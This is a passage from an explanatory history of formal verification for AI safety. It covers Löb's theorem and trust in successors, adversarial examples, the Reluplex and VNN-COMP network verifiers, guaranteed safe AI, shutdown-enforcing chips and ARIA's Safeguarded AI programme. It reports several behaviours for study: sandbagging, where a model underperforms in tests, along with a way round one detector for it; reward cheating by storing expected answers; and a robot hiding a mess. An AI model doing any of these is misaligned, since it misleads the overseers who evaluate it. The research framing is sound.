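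A commenter on Demski's *Seeking Collaborators* preferred to avoid the problem for as long as possible. They wanted more research that assumes a "fixed meta level", in which the learning algorithm stays the same while the AI it produces becomes very powerful. They thought this might make it easier to argue that the AI has some desirable properties, but that research on Löb's theorem would still matter for AI systems that improve themselves all the way to superintelligence.

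### Results since 2024

Later researchers have tried to change the assumptions that make Löb's theorem apply. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent when agents can reason about self-referential sentences. Game theorists, computer scientists and philosophers base most of their models of agents on these logics. The article proposes two replacements that avoid the inconsistency.

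Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, built on Armstrong's observation about probabilities. They studied agents that maximise expected utility, and defined an agent as trusting another agent, or its own future self, if it would leave the other unmodified when given the chance to change it.

Their simplest theorem concerns an agent that decides at the start how it will respond to every possible observation. If only its outward behaviour affects the result, it never gains by modifying itself, because it could have chosen the same behaviour directly. But this agent plans everything in a single calculation, so it never has to trust a later decision.

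Another of their theorems allows the agent to make decisions one at a time without knowing what it will choose later, but it requires much stronger assumptions. Each modification may change only one response and may not lead to further modifications. The agent must also estimate the value of its best later choice as accurately as if it already knew that choice. Demski and colleagues compared this to knowing how good one's next chess move will be before knowing which move it is. They called their results mathematical sketches and wrote that such theorems have a long way to go before they can offer significant practical advice. The theorems also don't show whether the agent's original goals are good, since an agent with harmful goals could be just as unwilling to change itself.

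*Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) still treats Löb's theorem as a constraint on AI systems that improve themselves, but not as proof that such improvement is impossible. It replaces exact self-verification with approximate trust in a successor over a limited period. It also describes the theorem as forbidding "full certification" of a successor, which is true only if certification means accepting everything the successor will ever prove. S1 could still fully certify that S2 stays within its memory limit.

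## 2012–2022: Neural networks replace hand-written programs

The research on successors assumed an AI whose code another system could reason about. In the same years, trained neural networks replaced hand-written programs as the most capable AI systems. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto won a large image recognition contest with a neural network later known as AlexNet. Over the next ten years, neural networks became the best systems for speech recognition, translation, the game of Go and finally open-ended conversation.

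Programmers still write code for a neural network, but the code is short and general. One program runs the network by multiplying the inputs by stored numbers called weights or parameters, adding up the results and passing them on. Another trains the network by adjusting the weights a little at a time until the outputs fit a large set of examples. Nobody writes rules for telling a cat from a dog. The ability to do this is spread over the weights, and AlexNet has about 60 million of them. A team could verify the program that runs the network, as others had verified seL4, and still not know which pictures the network labels correctly.

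### Programs that always finish

The usual building block of a neural network is the rectified linear unit (ReLU). It adds up its weighted inputs and outputs that sum if positive, and 0 otherwise. In a feed-forward network, the units form layers, and each layer takes its inputs only from earlier ones.

In *Reluplex* (2017), Katz, Barrett and colleagues examined 45 small feed-forward networks from a prototype collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network takes five numbers, such as the distance to another aircraft and the speeds of both, and scores five possible instructions, from "clear of conflict" to a strong turn left or right. The system chooses the instruction with the lowest score. The networks take up less than 3 megabytes, while the lookup table they were meant to replace needs over 2 gigabytes.

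One of these networks, with six layers of 50 ReLUs, performs about 13,000 multiplications for any input. It has no loop that could run forever, and a programmer could easily write it in a total language. Fixed-size feed-forward networks are therefore already a limited program class, and the halting problem doesn't arise for them.

But we can conclude almost nothing about safety from this. If somebody replaced all the weights, the network would still perform the same operations in the same order, but it might direct the aircraft straight at the other one. As with Drexler's distilled learners, limiting a system's size does not determine what it does within that limit.

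### Adversarial examples

A network can also do very well in tests and fail on inputs that look almost the same to people as ones it gets right. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues started from pictures that a network labelled correctly and searched for the smallest change that would produce a different label. They found such a change for every picture they tried, on every network they studied. For AlexNet, the average change was 0.0065 on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1, which is less than two of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary digital image. People could hardly see the change, but AlexNet labelled all the altered pictures "ostrich".

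Random changes do much less damage than deliberate ones. The researchers added so much random noise to pictures of handwritten digits that people could barely read them, and a network still labelled 51 per cent of them correctly. Deliberate changes about a sixteenth of that size reduced its accuracy to zero.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, attributed this weakness mainly to networks being close to linear, which lets many tiny changes add up. Suppose a unit computes a weighted sum of 10,000 pixels, where each weight is 0.1 or −0.1. Someone who knows the weights can change every pixel by 0.005 in whichever direction raises the total, and the total rises by 5. If the directions are random, the changes mostly cancel and the total typically moves by about 0.05.

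An attacker may not need the network's weights. Szegedy and colleagues took pictures they had made to fool one network and tested them on others, which misclassified between 2 and 87 per cent of them, depending on the pair of networks. Training on adversarial examples helps, and both groups reduced their networks' ordinary errors that way, but it doesn't show that no other adversarial examples remain. Ruling them out for even one picture requires showing that no possible small change to it would fool the network.

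### Checking two units by hand

A very small network shows what proving such a statement involves. It has two inputs, *x* and *y*, each ranging from −1 to 1, and two ReLUs.

```
first unit  = ReLU(x + y)
second unit = ReLU(x − y)
output      = first unit + second unit
```

Suppose the output must never exceed 3. There are infinitely many inputs, so nobody can try them all. A quick method is to work with ranges. Since *x* + *y* lies between −2 and 2, the first unit's output lies between 0 and 2. The second unit's output has the same range, so the network's output lies between 0 and 4. This range is correct but too wide to show whether the output can exceed 3. The first unit reaches 2 only when *y* is 1, and the second only when *y* is −1, so they can't both reach 2 at once.

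An exact method splits the problem into cases by whether each unit is on (passing its total through) or off (giving 0). In each case, the output is a simple formula without ReLUs.

| First unit | Second unit | Output | Highest possible value |
|---|---|---|---|
| on | on | (*x* + *y*) + (*x* − *y*) = 2*x* | 2 |
| on | off | *x* + *y* | 2 |
| off | on | *x* − *y* | 2 |
| off | off | 0 | 0 |

The output therefore never exceeds 2, and the requirement holds. If the limit had been 1.5, the first case would have produced a counterexample, such as *x* = 1 and *y* = 0.

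A third unit can double the number of cases to eight, and each further unit can double it again. An aircraft network with 300 units allows about 2 × 10⁹⁰ combinations. But a verifier can often skip a unit because it is always on or always off. For example, if the third unit were ReLU(*x* + *y* + 3), its total could never fall below 1, so it would always be on and there would still be only four cases. The fewer inputs a property covers, the more units are always on or always off.

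### Reluplex and the aircraft networks

Katz and colleagues proved that the problem is NP-complete, so probably no method can avoid the explosion of cases every time. Roughly, this means that anyone can quickly check a proposed counterexample by running the network on it, but every known method of finding one or ruling it out can take exponentially long.

Their proof turns logic puzzles into networks. Suppose *a*, *b* and *c* are each 1 for true or 0 for false, and a puzzle requires at least one of them to be true. The formula 1 − ReLU(1 − *a* − *b* − *c*) gives 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't. A network can contain one such unit for each of a hundred conditions and add up the results. Its output can reach 100 only if some choice of true and false satisfies every condition. A fast way to bound the outputs of all networks would therefore solve all such puzzles quickly, which most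 computer scientists believe is impossible. (The full proof adds units that keep the inputs close to 0 or 1.)

Their verifier, also called Reluplex, delays splitting into cases for as long as it can. It stores each unit's total and output as separate values, allows them to be temporarily inconsistent, and repairs the inconsistencies one by one. It treats "on" and "off" as separate cases only after repairing the same unit five times. Splitting on about a tenth of the units was often enough to determine the state of all the others.

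Earlier verifiers designed for neural networks could handle only 10 to 20 hidden units. Using Reluplex, the researchers proved that 42 of the aircraft networks never choose "clear of conflict" in certain situations where another aircraft is directly ahead. They also tested whether this instruction always scores below a certain limit when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. This took more than four and a half days of computing, and they proved it for 41 networks but ran out of time on four. For another property they found a counterexample, which confirmed a disagreement with the lookup table that simulations had also shown. The developers planned to retrain that network.

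These results were less certain than the seL4 proof. Reluplex used rounded arithmetic for speed, so Katz and colleagues did not claim that its answers were guaranteed to be correct. They hoped later versions would produce proofs that a separate checker could verify.

### What verifiers could handle in 2026

Researchers have held a competition for network verifiers every year since 2020. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports the results for thirteen tools. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, 1,982 with a proof and the rest with a counterexample. Three tools settled all 186 problems about the aircraft networks within a limit of 116 seconds per problem, though some of these problems had originally taken days.

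Many of the problems involve checking whether a picture keeps its label under small changes. Others involve checking whether a network's predictions of power grid flows stay within physical limits, whether a database network's error is bounded, or whether an estimate of an aircraft part's remaining life moves in the right direction when a sensor reading changes.

The largest network, an image classifier called VGGNet16, has 138 million parameters. The winner proved all 18 properties about it, which involve changes to as few as one pixel or as many as all 150,528 pixel values. Size alone can be a misleading measure of how hard a proof is, because changing one pixel may leave nearly every unit in the same state.

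Transformers, the type of network behind modern language models, are much harder to verify. The competition's two transformers for labelling pictures had only 68,000 to 76,000 parameters, and their designers had reduced the number of layers to make verification easier. When every pixel could change by 1/255, the winner proved 123 of the 200 properties, and another tool reported proving all 200. The designers had removed pictures with known counterexamples and warned that the test might therefore fail to expose a faulty verifier.

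The concern is justified, since eight of the thirteen tools, including the winner, gave at least one main-track answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. The runner-up, Vibecheck, gave no such answers.

Two researchers at Stony Brook University built Vibecheck in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI programming tool. The organisers eventually want to require tools to submit proofs, so that nobody has to trust the verifier.

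A few researchers have tried to certify language models. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) covers the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2, a 2019 model from OpenAI. The method certified the model's next token (a word or part of a word) for 40 per cent of 50 inputs when the numbers representing the input could change by at most 0.002. A smaller safety margin raised this to 54 per cent, but some of those certificates were false. A margin justified by testing is weaker evidence than a proof.

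| Network | Parameters | Source of the figure | What people established |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft network | 13,000 | Ladner and colleagues | All 186 competition problems settled |
| Picture transformers | 68,000–76,000 | Ladner and colleagues | 123 of 200 properties proved by the winner |
| GPT-2, small version | 124 million | *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* | One next token, for tiny changes, in 40 per cent of cases |
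| VGGNet16 | 138 million | Ladner and colleagues | All 18 properties proved by the winner |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | OpenAI's 2020 paper on the model | No comparable result |

GPT-3 is about 1,270 times as large as VGGNet16 and more than two million times as large as the picture transformers. OpenAI did not disclose GPT-4's size in its 2023 report on the model, so outsiders cannot extend the comparison exactly to the company's later flagship models.

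### Sound checks on tiny networks

The range method from the two-unit example is much faster than splitting into cases, and it never wrongly accepts a network. *AI Safety via Static Analysis* (gelisam, 2026), a programmer's blog post from March, describes two online demonstrations that use it. In the first, a small network gives the right answer for nearly every position on a grid, but its few mistakes are in different positions after each training run. The verifier confirms that none of the mistakes is in the top row, without finding them. It may reject a network that is safe, in which case the developer trains another. Retraining until the verifier accepted a network didn't work, so gelisam also had to change the training method.

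The second demonstration concerns sandbagging, in which a model performs badly in tests to hide what it can do. Each row of the grid is a situation, either a test or real use, and each column is a sum to calculate. gelisam calls a model honest if it makes at least one mistake in every row, because a sandbagging model would make none in real use. The verifier looks for a column in which every answer is wrong, because such a column guarantees a mistake in every row.

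The check is sound for this definition, but the definition misses some sandbagging. A model would pass if it got one particular sum wrong everywhere, failed half of the other sums in tests, and answered them all correctly in real use. The method also doesn't yet extend to language models, because their attention layers, which combine information from different parts of the input, make the calculated ranges too wide to be useful.

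### The missing specification

Even a perfect verifier needs a specification to check a program against. In *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2016) asked what the specification would be for the part of a self-driving car that distinguishes people from other objects. Nobody has a formula that defines which arrangements of pixels show a person. Anyone who had such a formula could use it to recognise people and would hardly need the network.

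Researchers therefore usually prove instead that the network's label stays the same within a small distance of a chosen picture. If that label is wrong, the proof guarantees that nearby pictures get the same wrong label. The proof also does not cover a new photograph taken from another angle.

People can get the requirement wrong even for a simple system. Katz and colleagues expected that "clear of conflict" would never be the worst-scoring instruction when the other aircraft was distant and much slower. They found that 35 networks violated this requirement, but later concluded that the behaviour was acceptable because the networks are strongly biased toward repeating their previous instruction.

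Seshia and colleagues suggested specifying the whole machine instead. Engineers can easily state, without referring to pixels, that a car must keep a minimum distance from every object. They can then work out what conditions in the surroundings would let the car meet this requirement, and have the car monitor those conditions as it drives. This is a good approach for cars, though someone still has to model traffic and human drivers. It helps much less with a system that only produces answers, because there is no distance to measure.

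"Harmless" is harder to define than "person". The same list of cleaning products that produce poisonous gas when mixed can protect a family or help a poisoner. One set of problems in the 2026 competition comes fairly close to this subject. It uses small networks that classify sentences, for example to detect when a user is asking whether a chatbot is human. A language model first turns each sentence and several rewordings of it into lists of numbers. The verifier then checks whether every point in a box around those lists gets the same label. Ladner and colleagues reported that the best tools proved this for 418 boxes and found counterexamples in the other 662. The proofs don't cover the language model that produces the numbers, or rewordings that fall outside the box.

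Another response was to have the machine learn the requirement too. In 2017 Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind trained a simulated robot to do a backflip by asking people about 900 times which of two short clips looked better. A second network learned to predict these choices and supplied the reward. Developers later used the same approach to make language models more helpful and less harmful. This approach works without a written definition of the requirement, but the learned reward is a network whose weights nobody can interpret, so it can't serve as the specification that a proof needs.

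### A network in a loop

A language model computes each token in a known number of steps. To write an answer, a program adds that token to the text and runs the network again, repeating this until the network produces a token that marks the end. GPT-2 chooses among 50,257 tokens, so there are about 10⁴⁷ possible ten-token sequences, and a certificate for one next token covers very little of what the model can write.

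If the program also gives the network a memory and tools, the combination can do far more than the network alone. For example, a network might look only at the last digit of a number in memory. If the digit is even, it calls a tool that halves the number. Otherwise, it calls one that triples the number and adds 1. The loop stops when the number is 1. Each run of the network takes a fraction of a second, but nobody has proved that the loop eventually stops for every positive whole number.

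The same construction works for any computation. A Turing machine consists of a finite table of rules and an unlimited tape, and a small network can implement the table. A fixed network run in a loop with unlimited memory is therefore Turing-complete. Letting a language model write and run Python is an even more direct way to achieve this. Real memory is limited, but that makes little practical difference.

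Operators can restore the guarantee that the system finishes by using Turner's sledge-hammer, capping the number of network runs at, say, 1,000. They can also use an operating system to restrict which files and machines the tools can reach. Both limits work whatever the network's weights are, as Omohundro's early restrictions would. Neither ensures that the emails the system is allowed to send are honest.

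People can sometimes prove more about a loop by induction. One group of problems in the 2026 competition concerns networks that control simple machines. The verifier checks whether one step from any state in a safe region always leads to a state in that region. If it does, a machine that starts in the region stays safe however long it runs. Three tools settled all 12 problems, proving the property in six and refuting it in the other six. But these networks have at most about 4,000 parameters, each machine's state is two to six numbers, and the machine's designers can write down how it moves. Nobody has a comparable description of the people and computers that a language model interacts with.

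### How the research agendas changed

In 2016 Steinhardt and Christiano, who had both debated proofs on LessWrong, wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* with four other researchers. Their main example was a cleaning robot that learns from rewards. It might knock over a vase because that is faster than going around it, or cover up a mess so that it no longer detects one. The paper set out five problems: side effects, cheating on the reward, supervision when human feedback is limited, safe exploration, and unfamiliar surroundings. Researchers could study all five through experiments on existing systems, without a proof about the robot's program.

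In 2016, Seshia and colleagues kept the goal of proof but listed five obstacles: modelling the environment, writing the specification, modelling a system that learns, making verification fast enough, and designing systems to be correct from the start. MIRI added a second research agenda that year, on machine learning. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, which Steinhardt and others published in 2021, listed robustness as one of four broad areas, alongside monitoring, alignment and the safety of the wider systems around a model. Formal proof became a central proposal again only with guaranteed safe AI in 2024.

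The change happened partly because people could no longer read the program. Szegedy and colleagues found that the pictures that most strongly activated a single unit shared a feature, such as a round stroke. But the pictures that most strongly activated a random combination of units had just as much in common. A reader therefore can't look up the meaning of a unit and use it in a proof, as they could with a variable in a program.

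Designers also lost control of how a system divides its work. Russell and colleagues had hoped to verify AI systems that had separate modules for predictions, estimates of the current situation, goals and policies, by combining the guarantees for each module. The designer of a neural network chooses the number and type of layers, but training determines whether anything inside it corresponds to a goal or a prediction. The modular approach still works where a network is only one part of a machine, such as the camera system of a car.

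Omohundro had wanted a clear roadmap to safety before anyone hurried to build general AI. According to OpenAI's papers, its largest language model grew from 1.5 billion parameters in 2019 to 175 billion in 2020. The company released ChatGPT to the public in November 2022. Drexler's expectation that people would use powerful systems they didn't understand proved more accurate.

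## 2023–2026: The early proposals return with AI that writes proofs

By 2023 neural networks were still very hard to verify, but they could write computer programs and had begun to find formal proofs. Omohundro and Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, saw this as a chance to revive the older plan. In *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023), they named Omohundro's scaffolding paper as one origin of their approach. They wanted neural networks to discover useful methods and write proofs about them, so that people could deploy ordinary programs with the proofs attached.

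### Programs that carry a proof

The plan depends on proof-carrying code, an idea from George Necula's 1998 thesis. A supplier delivers a program together with a proof that it meets a specification, and the customer's computer checks the proof before running the program. Suppose a hospital accepts only programs that never send patient records over the network. If someone adds a line that sends them, the old proof no longer fits the program, and nobody can write a valid new one because the program no longer meets the specification.

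Tegmark and Omohundro described three steps:

1. AI systems discover algorithms and knowledge by learning.
2. AI systems turn these into proof-carrying code.
3. Manufacturers build hardware and operating systems that run only code with a proof, and that demand more where the risk is greater.

People keep control of the specifications, with help from AI. AI may write the code and the proof, but not the checker. The checker for the proof system Metamath is only 300 lines of Python and runs in time proportional to the length of the proof.

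Finding a proof means searching through an enormous number of possibilities. If each step offers two choices, there are about 1.1 trillion possible 40-step proofs. Correctly guessing a statement that the proof reaches halfway reduces this to two 20-step searches, with about two million possibilities in total. Tegmark and Omohundro hoped that language models would be good at guessing such statements, because people use them to explain their arguments. They also pointed to rapid progress, from an OpenAI system that proved 56.5 per cent of Metamath theorems in 2020 to a Meta system that proved 82.6 per cent in 2022.

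### Turning a network into readable code

The two researchers expected to prove little about language models directly, because the models' inner workings looked too messy. They argued that networks are valuable because they learn well, and that once training is over, any program that computes the same thing could replace the network.

One way to get such a program is to have a language model write what it has learned as code. Tegmark and Omohundro worried that this might require an AI as capable as a person, by which time it could be too late. Another way is mechanistic interpretability, in which researchers or other AI systems study a network's weights to work out what algorithm it has learned.

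In a talk called *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark described a success that he called a toy example. An automated method examined a network that had learned to add and produced Python code for its algorithm. The researchers then used the verification language Dafny to prove that the algorithm adds any numbers correctly, including numbers outside the training set.

Addition has a short algorithm and an exact specification. Nobody knows whether the ability to hold a conversation can also be translated into readable code, or whether a faithful translation of a model's billions of weights would be as hard to understand as the weights. Drexler's distillation avoided this problem because developers could make a learner smaller without reading it.

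### The old limits in new hardware

Much of the rest of the 2023 plan resembles earlier proposals.

| Part of the 2023 plan | Earlier counterpart | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| A small checker judges proofs from an untrusted AI | Christiano's proof filter | The AI no longer has to run inside an encrypted box |
| Chips run only code that carries a proof | Omohundro's limit to specified hardware | The rule covers everyone's programs |
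| Chips need a steady supply of digital tokens | Omohundro's reliable shutdown | The chip enforces the shutdown, whatever the program's goals |
| Fixed rules govern changes to other rules | Omohundro's limits on self-improvement | The rules can also require a vote by people |
| Secure devices guard laboratories, drones and weapons | Omohundro's global immune system | The devices block an action unless it comes with a proof |

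The chips need new tokens to keep running. If each token lasts ten minutes and a chip never holds a spare, whoever issues the tokens can stop every AI that depends on them within ten minutes by withholding new ones. Other chips could have an expiry date or work only in certain places.

Omohundro had earlier proposed detecting and stopping AI systems without limits. In 2023, he and Tegmark proposed denying them hardware, which would be much more effective if it worked. They gave the example of terrorists who want an AI to design a virus and drones to spread it. The chips would not run the AI, the DNA machine would not make the virus and the drones would not take off, unless each had a proof of safety. But all manufacturers of sufficiently powerful hardware would have to follow the same standard, and the chips would have to withstand physical attack. Tegmark and Omohundro suggested sensors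 that detect tampering and erase a chip's secret keys, but they listed proving that such sensors catch every possible attack as an unsolved problem.

In 2023, Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro called their plan the only path to controllable AGI. They argued mainly that if a safety property of a finite computer has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, and a powerful enough AI may find that way. This is correct in principle, because checking every state the computer can reach would settle the question. But there are usually far too many states to check, so a system can be safe even though nobody will ever find the proof, or have a flaw that no attacker will ever find. The argument is a good reason to design systems that have short proofs, but it doesn't show that every other approach must fail.

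### Guaranteed safe AI

Proofs about code leave out what happens after the code acts. In May 2024, seventeen researchers proposed a framework that covers the outside world too. They included Omohundro, Tegmark and Russell, as well as Christian Szegedy, who had helped discover adversarial examples, and Clark Barrett, one of the researchers behind Reluplex. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, gave the name "guaranteed safe AI" to approaches with three parts:

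- The **world model** is a mathematical description of how the AI's outputs affect the world.
- The **safety specification** states which effects are acceptable.
- The **verifier** produces evidence that anyone can check that the AI meets the specification, according to the world model.

In a simple case, the verifier has to establish this:

```
for every output the AI may produce:
    probability of harm, according to the world model  ≤  accepted limit
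```

One of their examples is an AI that decides whether a laboratory may make a given DNA sequence. The specification limits the risk of harmful uses, and the world model describes how molecular structures cause disease. The AI itself can be a network that nobody understands, because the verifier must approve its output before it takes effect. Christiano's filter worked in a similar way, but it checked mathematical proofs, which doesn't require a world model.

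Dalrymple had also learned from Drexler, whom he thanked for a 2023 design. In that design, separate parts of an AI system specify a problem, solve it and check the solution, much like the teams of specialists in Drexler's 2015 report.

The framework grades each part by how much safety it would provide if it worked. These are some of the levels:

| Part | A low level | A middle level | The highest level |
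|---|---|---|---|
| World model (0–5) | 1: a trained simulator that nobody can interpret | 3: models of cause and effect that human experts have fully checked | 5: no model, because the specification must hold in every possible world |
| Specification (0–7) | 2: a rule in ordinary language that an AI interprets | 4: a logical formula that uses networks to recognise some human concepts | 7: everything people might want, in all contexts |
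| Verifier (0–10) | 1: improvised tests | 6: tests that would cover every input if they ran forever | 10: a proven limit on the probability of failure, with a proof people can read |

Dalrymple and colleagues wrote that strong guarantees need a verifier at level 8 or above. Level 9 differs from level 10 only in that the proof may be too long for people to read, which isn't a problem if they trust a small program to check it. The limits Omohundro wanted for S1 would need only a level 3 specification, which is written by hand and covers a few properties that are fairly easy to express. His later systems would need much higher specification levels because they were supposed to act in the world.

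### How an uncertain model weakens the guarantee

A world model may be wrong, and the framework tries to include that possibility in the guarantee. Suppose someone proves that a system stays safe for *n* steps according to the model, and the model is wrong on each step with a probability of at most ε. The system then stays safe in the real world with a probability of at least

```
(1 − ε)ⁿ
```

If the system takes one step a second and ε is one in a million, this comes to 92 per cent for a day but only 7 per cent for 30 days. The true figure may be much higher, because an error in the model doesn't always lead to harm. But the drop shows why Dalrymple and colleagues suggested approving a system for a short time and verifying it again before it continues. They also wanted a monitor to watch for signs that the model is wrong, and a trustworthy backup system to take over, as in the simplex architecture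 that Kathleen Fisher had recommended.

People are especially hard to model, so the framework lets a model list everything a person might do without predicting which they will do. Suppose a pedestrian stands six metres from a car's path and can move at up to three metres a second. The model allows any movement within that speed, so the car must always be able to stop within two seconds. The proof then holds whether the pedestrian runs into the road or stands still.

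This works well for cars but is much less useful for a system that gives advice. A model that includes every possible reaction to a message includes a reader hurting someone after reading it, whatever the message says. The verifier would therefore have to reject every message unless people added assumptions about how readers behave.

### A prover with little knowledge of the world

The framework also requires an enormous amount of proof work. To do it, Dalrymple and colleagues proposed an AI that interacts only with a theorem prover and is allowed only to add to a library of formal facts. It would learn from the literature on mathematics and computer science, translate informal statements into formal ones and try to prove them. Successful proofs would serve as training data for the next round.

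This is close to the theorem-proving version of S1, plus Drexler's control over knowledge. The researchers argued that such an AI would have no significant knowledge of the outside world and no opportunity to influence it. The claim about knowledge seems too strong, since the computer science literature covers networks, processors and how people break into them in detail. The restriction on actions is easier to enforce.

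### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

David Dalrymple, who goes by davidad, had a chance to try these ideas on a large scale at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funding body. His Safeguarded AI programme began in mid-2024 with £59 million. According to its 2025 web page, *Safeguarded AI*, the programme aimed to develop the safety standards that transformational AI needs. It planned to show that AI could do valuable work in areas such as energy and supply chains under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would persuade people to deploy powerful AI only behind a "gatekeeper" that verifies what the AI does.

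The programme changed direction because AI improved faster than Dalrymple had expected. In November 2025 ARIA dropped a planned phase to train specialised AI for the programme's tools. Dalrymple explained in an ARIA interview, *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), that general AI systems would probably soon have many of the necessary abilities anyway. ARIA moved that phase's £18 million into the tools themselves.

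The programme then made cybersecurity its main application and cancelled a planned call for projects on physical systems. Nora Ammann, who had helped run the programme from the start, took over as director, and Dalrymple became an adviser. In *Safeguarded AI*, the revised programme thesis of May 2026, Ammann wrote that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely and that the programme would concentrate on making society more resilient.

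By December 2026, ARIA was funding eight projects with £22 million to find out whether AI can help prove that widely used software and hardware is secure. The projects range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

Cybersecurity is a sensible choice because the specifications are comparatively easy to write and earlier work succeeded. In a DARPA programme led by Kathleen Fisher, later ARIA's chief executive, verified components such as seL4 withstood sustained attacks by testers on real machines, including a crewed helicopter. But the new aim is narrower. A verified firewall protects a power station from any AI that attacks it, but it doesn't limit what the AI can do elsewhere. Omohundro's plan needed both secure infrastructure and provable limits on AI, and ARIA now puts most of its effort into the infrastructure.

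### Tools for AI systems that write proofs

The programme's tools are meant for many AI agents working at once. One planned database would store programs, specifications and proofs together, and could accept a theorem only if it came with a valid proof. The agents could then use each other's results without trusting each other. ARIA originally called this part of the programme "Scaffolding". It used the word for the software that builds and checks proofs, while Omohundro used it for his series of limited systems.

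The tools would also handle certificates, which are mathematical objects that are hard to find but easy to check. Suppose a controller halves its error at every step, while an outside disturbance changes it by up to 1 in either direction. An AI might propose that an error between −2 and 2 will always stay in that range. A checker only has to confirm that halving such an error puts it between −1 and 1, so the disturbance cannot push it past −2 or 2. For more complicated machines, an AI can train a small network to act as the certificate. Someone then has to verify that network, but not the much larger search that produced it.

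Dalrymple saw another advantage in checked proofs. An AI rewarded for passing tests may learn to cheat, for example by storing the expected answers. A proof has to cover every input, so this trick no longer works. The AI can still exploit a bad specification, as with the sorting program that meets its requirement by returning an empty list.

### What AI can prove in 2026

In February 2026, OpenAI ran an internal model on ten research problems from the First Proof challenge. The answers were ordinary written proofs, and OpenAI acknowledged in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that such proofs were hard to check without expert review.

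In August OpenAI released solutions to ten problems that had seen no progress on their main question for at least ten years. It also published proofs of all ten in Lean, a widely used proof system. Lean lets an author write "sorry" in place of a missing step, and Quartz (2026) reported that these proofs contained no "sorry". According to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, the model produced the mathematical arguments, and the company's staff helped prepare the manuscripts and formalise the proofs.

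OpenAI put the cost at less than $2,000 per problem. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, pointed out that the company had not disclosed how many other problems it had spent that much on without success. The ten results therefore don't show how often the model succeeds. Failures matter less for Christiano's purposes, because a checker rejects incorrect proofs and people can try again.

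In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts, too many for a small group of experts to review quickly. Many include Lean proofs that a machine has checked. For those, people still need to confirm that the formal statement means the same as the original problem, but they don't have to follow the whole argument. The results without Lean proofs may contain errors.

These results cover only part of the work that the scaffolding plan assigned to S1. S1 had to prove that circuits and programs stay within their limits, which more often requires long proofs full of tedious cases than new mathematical ideas. AI already writes programs much faster than people can verify them. Ammann cited a test in which the language model Claude Opus 4.6 rewrote 16,000 lines of biology programs, which would have taken a human engineer an estimated 2 to 17 weeks. At the rate of the original seL4 kernel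 proof, verifying that many lines would take about 24 person-years. Most programs are probably easier to verify than a kernel, but the gap between writing and verifying them is still very large.

Nobody had a clear idea how far AI could close the gap. In a call for proposals that closed in July 2026, ARIA asked applicants to identify the most ambitious security-critical systems that people could verify with the AI available at the time.

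The order of events also differs from Omohundro's plan. He wanted a provably limited system to do the early proof work, so that people would have guarantees before they built anything stronger. The AI systems that now write proofs are large general models without such guarantees. Christiano's proposal fits this situation better, because he assumed that the author of the proof might be dangerous.

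Better AI can also weaken security that rests on unproved assumptions, because a proof that an attacker must first solve a hard problem gives less assurance as AI gets better at solving hard problems. Willison noted that Anthropic had used one of its Claude models to find weaknesses in cryptography, for $100,000. Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) lists lattice cryptography among the fields in which OpenAI's new model, GPT-6 Astra, had produced results. Christiano's encrypted box relied on a lattice problem being hard, and the 2023 hardware plan relies on secret keys and signatures. Neither report suggests that the methods these two proposals need have failed.

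### Can a proof cover the physical world?

The best-known criticism of the new proposals is Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (August 2024). Dickson argued that formal verification works on systems whose rules people have completely written down, and that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of such rules. Even with complete rules, he wrote, it would be very difficult to get accurate enough data about the starting conditions. Engineers had known about these limits for decades, and he was puzzled that prominent advocates of verification had mostly dismissed them.

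In a comment under *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Omohundro agreed with most of Dickson's specific points but drew different conclusions. He accepted that the limited use of formal methods so far was some evidence of serious difficulties, but he expected that within a decade adversaries would be much more powerful and AI would be much better at mathematics. He was right about the mathematics, which took less than a decade. But Dickson's objection remains, because an AI that proves theorems well can't derive facts about biology that nobody has measured.

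Dalrymple and colleagues had conceded much the same, writing that even a perfect model of physics would not be enough to determine whether a molecule is poisonous, since that also depends on facts about human cells. Goertzel had earlier worried that a new theory of physics could make a safety proof irrelevant, and *On Controllability of AI* (2020) repeats this concern. Dalrymple and colleagues had a better answer here, which was that current theories are extremely accurate under ordinary conditions and the specification can require the system to stay within those conditions.

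They also replied to the claim that the world is too complex to model. They argued that if an AI can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to threaten humanity, then sufficiently accurate models must be possible. This doesn't quite follow, because an attacker needs to predict the results of only one plan, while a guarantee has to cover everything the system might do. The attacker's model may also be a network that nobody can check. Their stronger reply was that every method of making AI safe depends on assumptions about the world, and that a formal model at least lets others see and dispute them.

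How much biology a proof needs depends on the specification. Tegmark and Omohundro wanted DNA machines that provably cannot make certain pathogens. If people supply a list of forbidden sequences, the proof only has to show that a program correctly compares each order with the list. Proving that a machine will never make anything harmful requires much more biology. The speaker in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a recorded talk, said that proposals of this kind would need something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. People don't yet know what all the DNA in the human body does.

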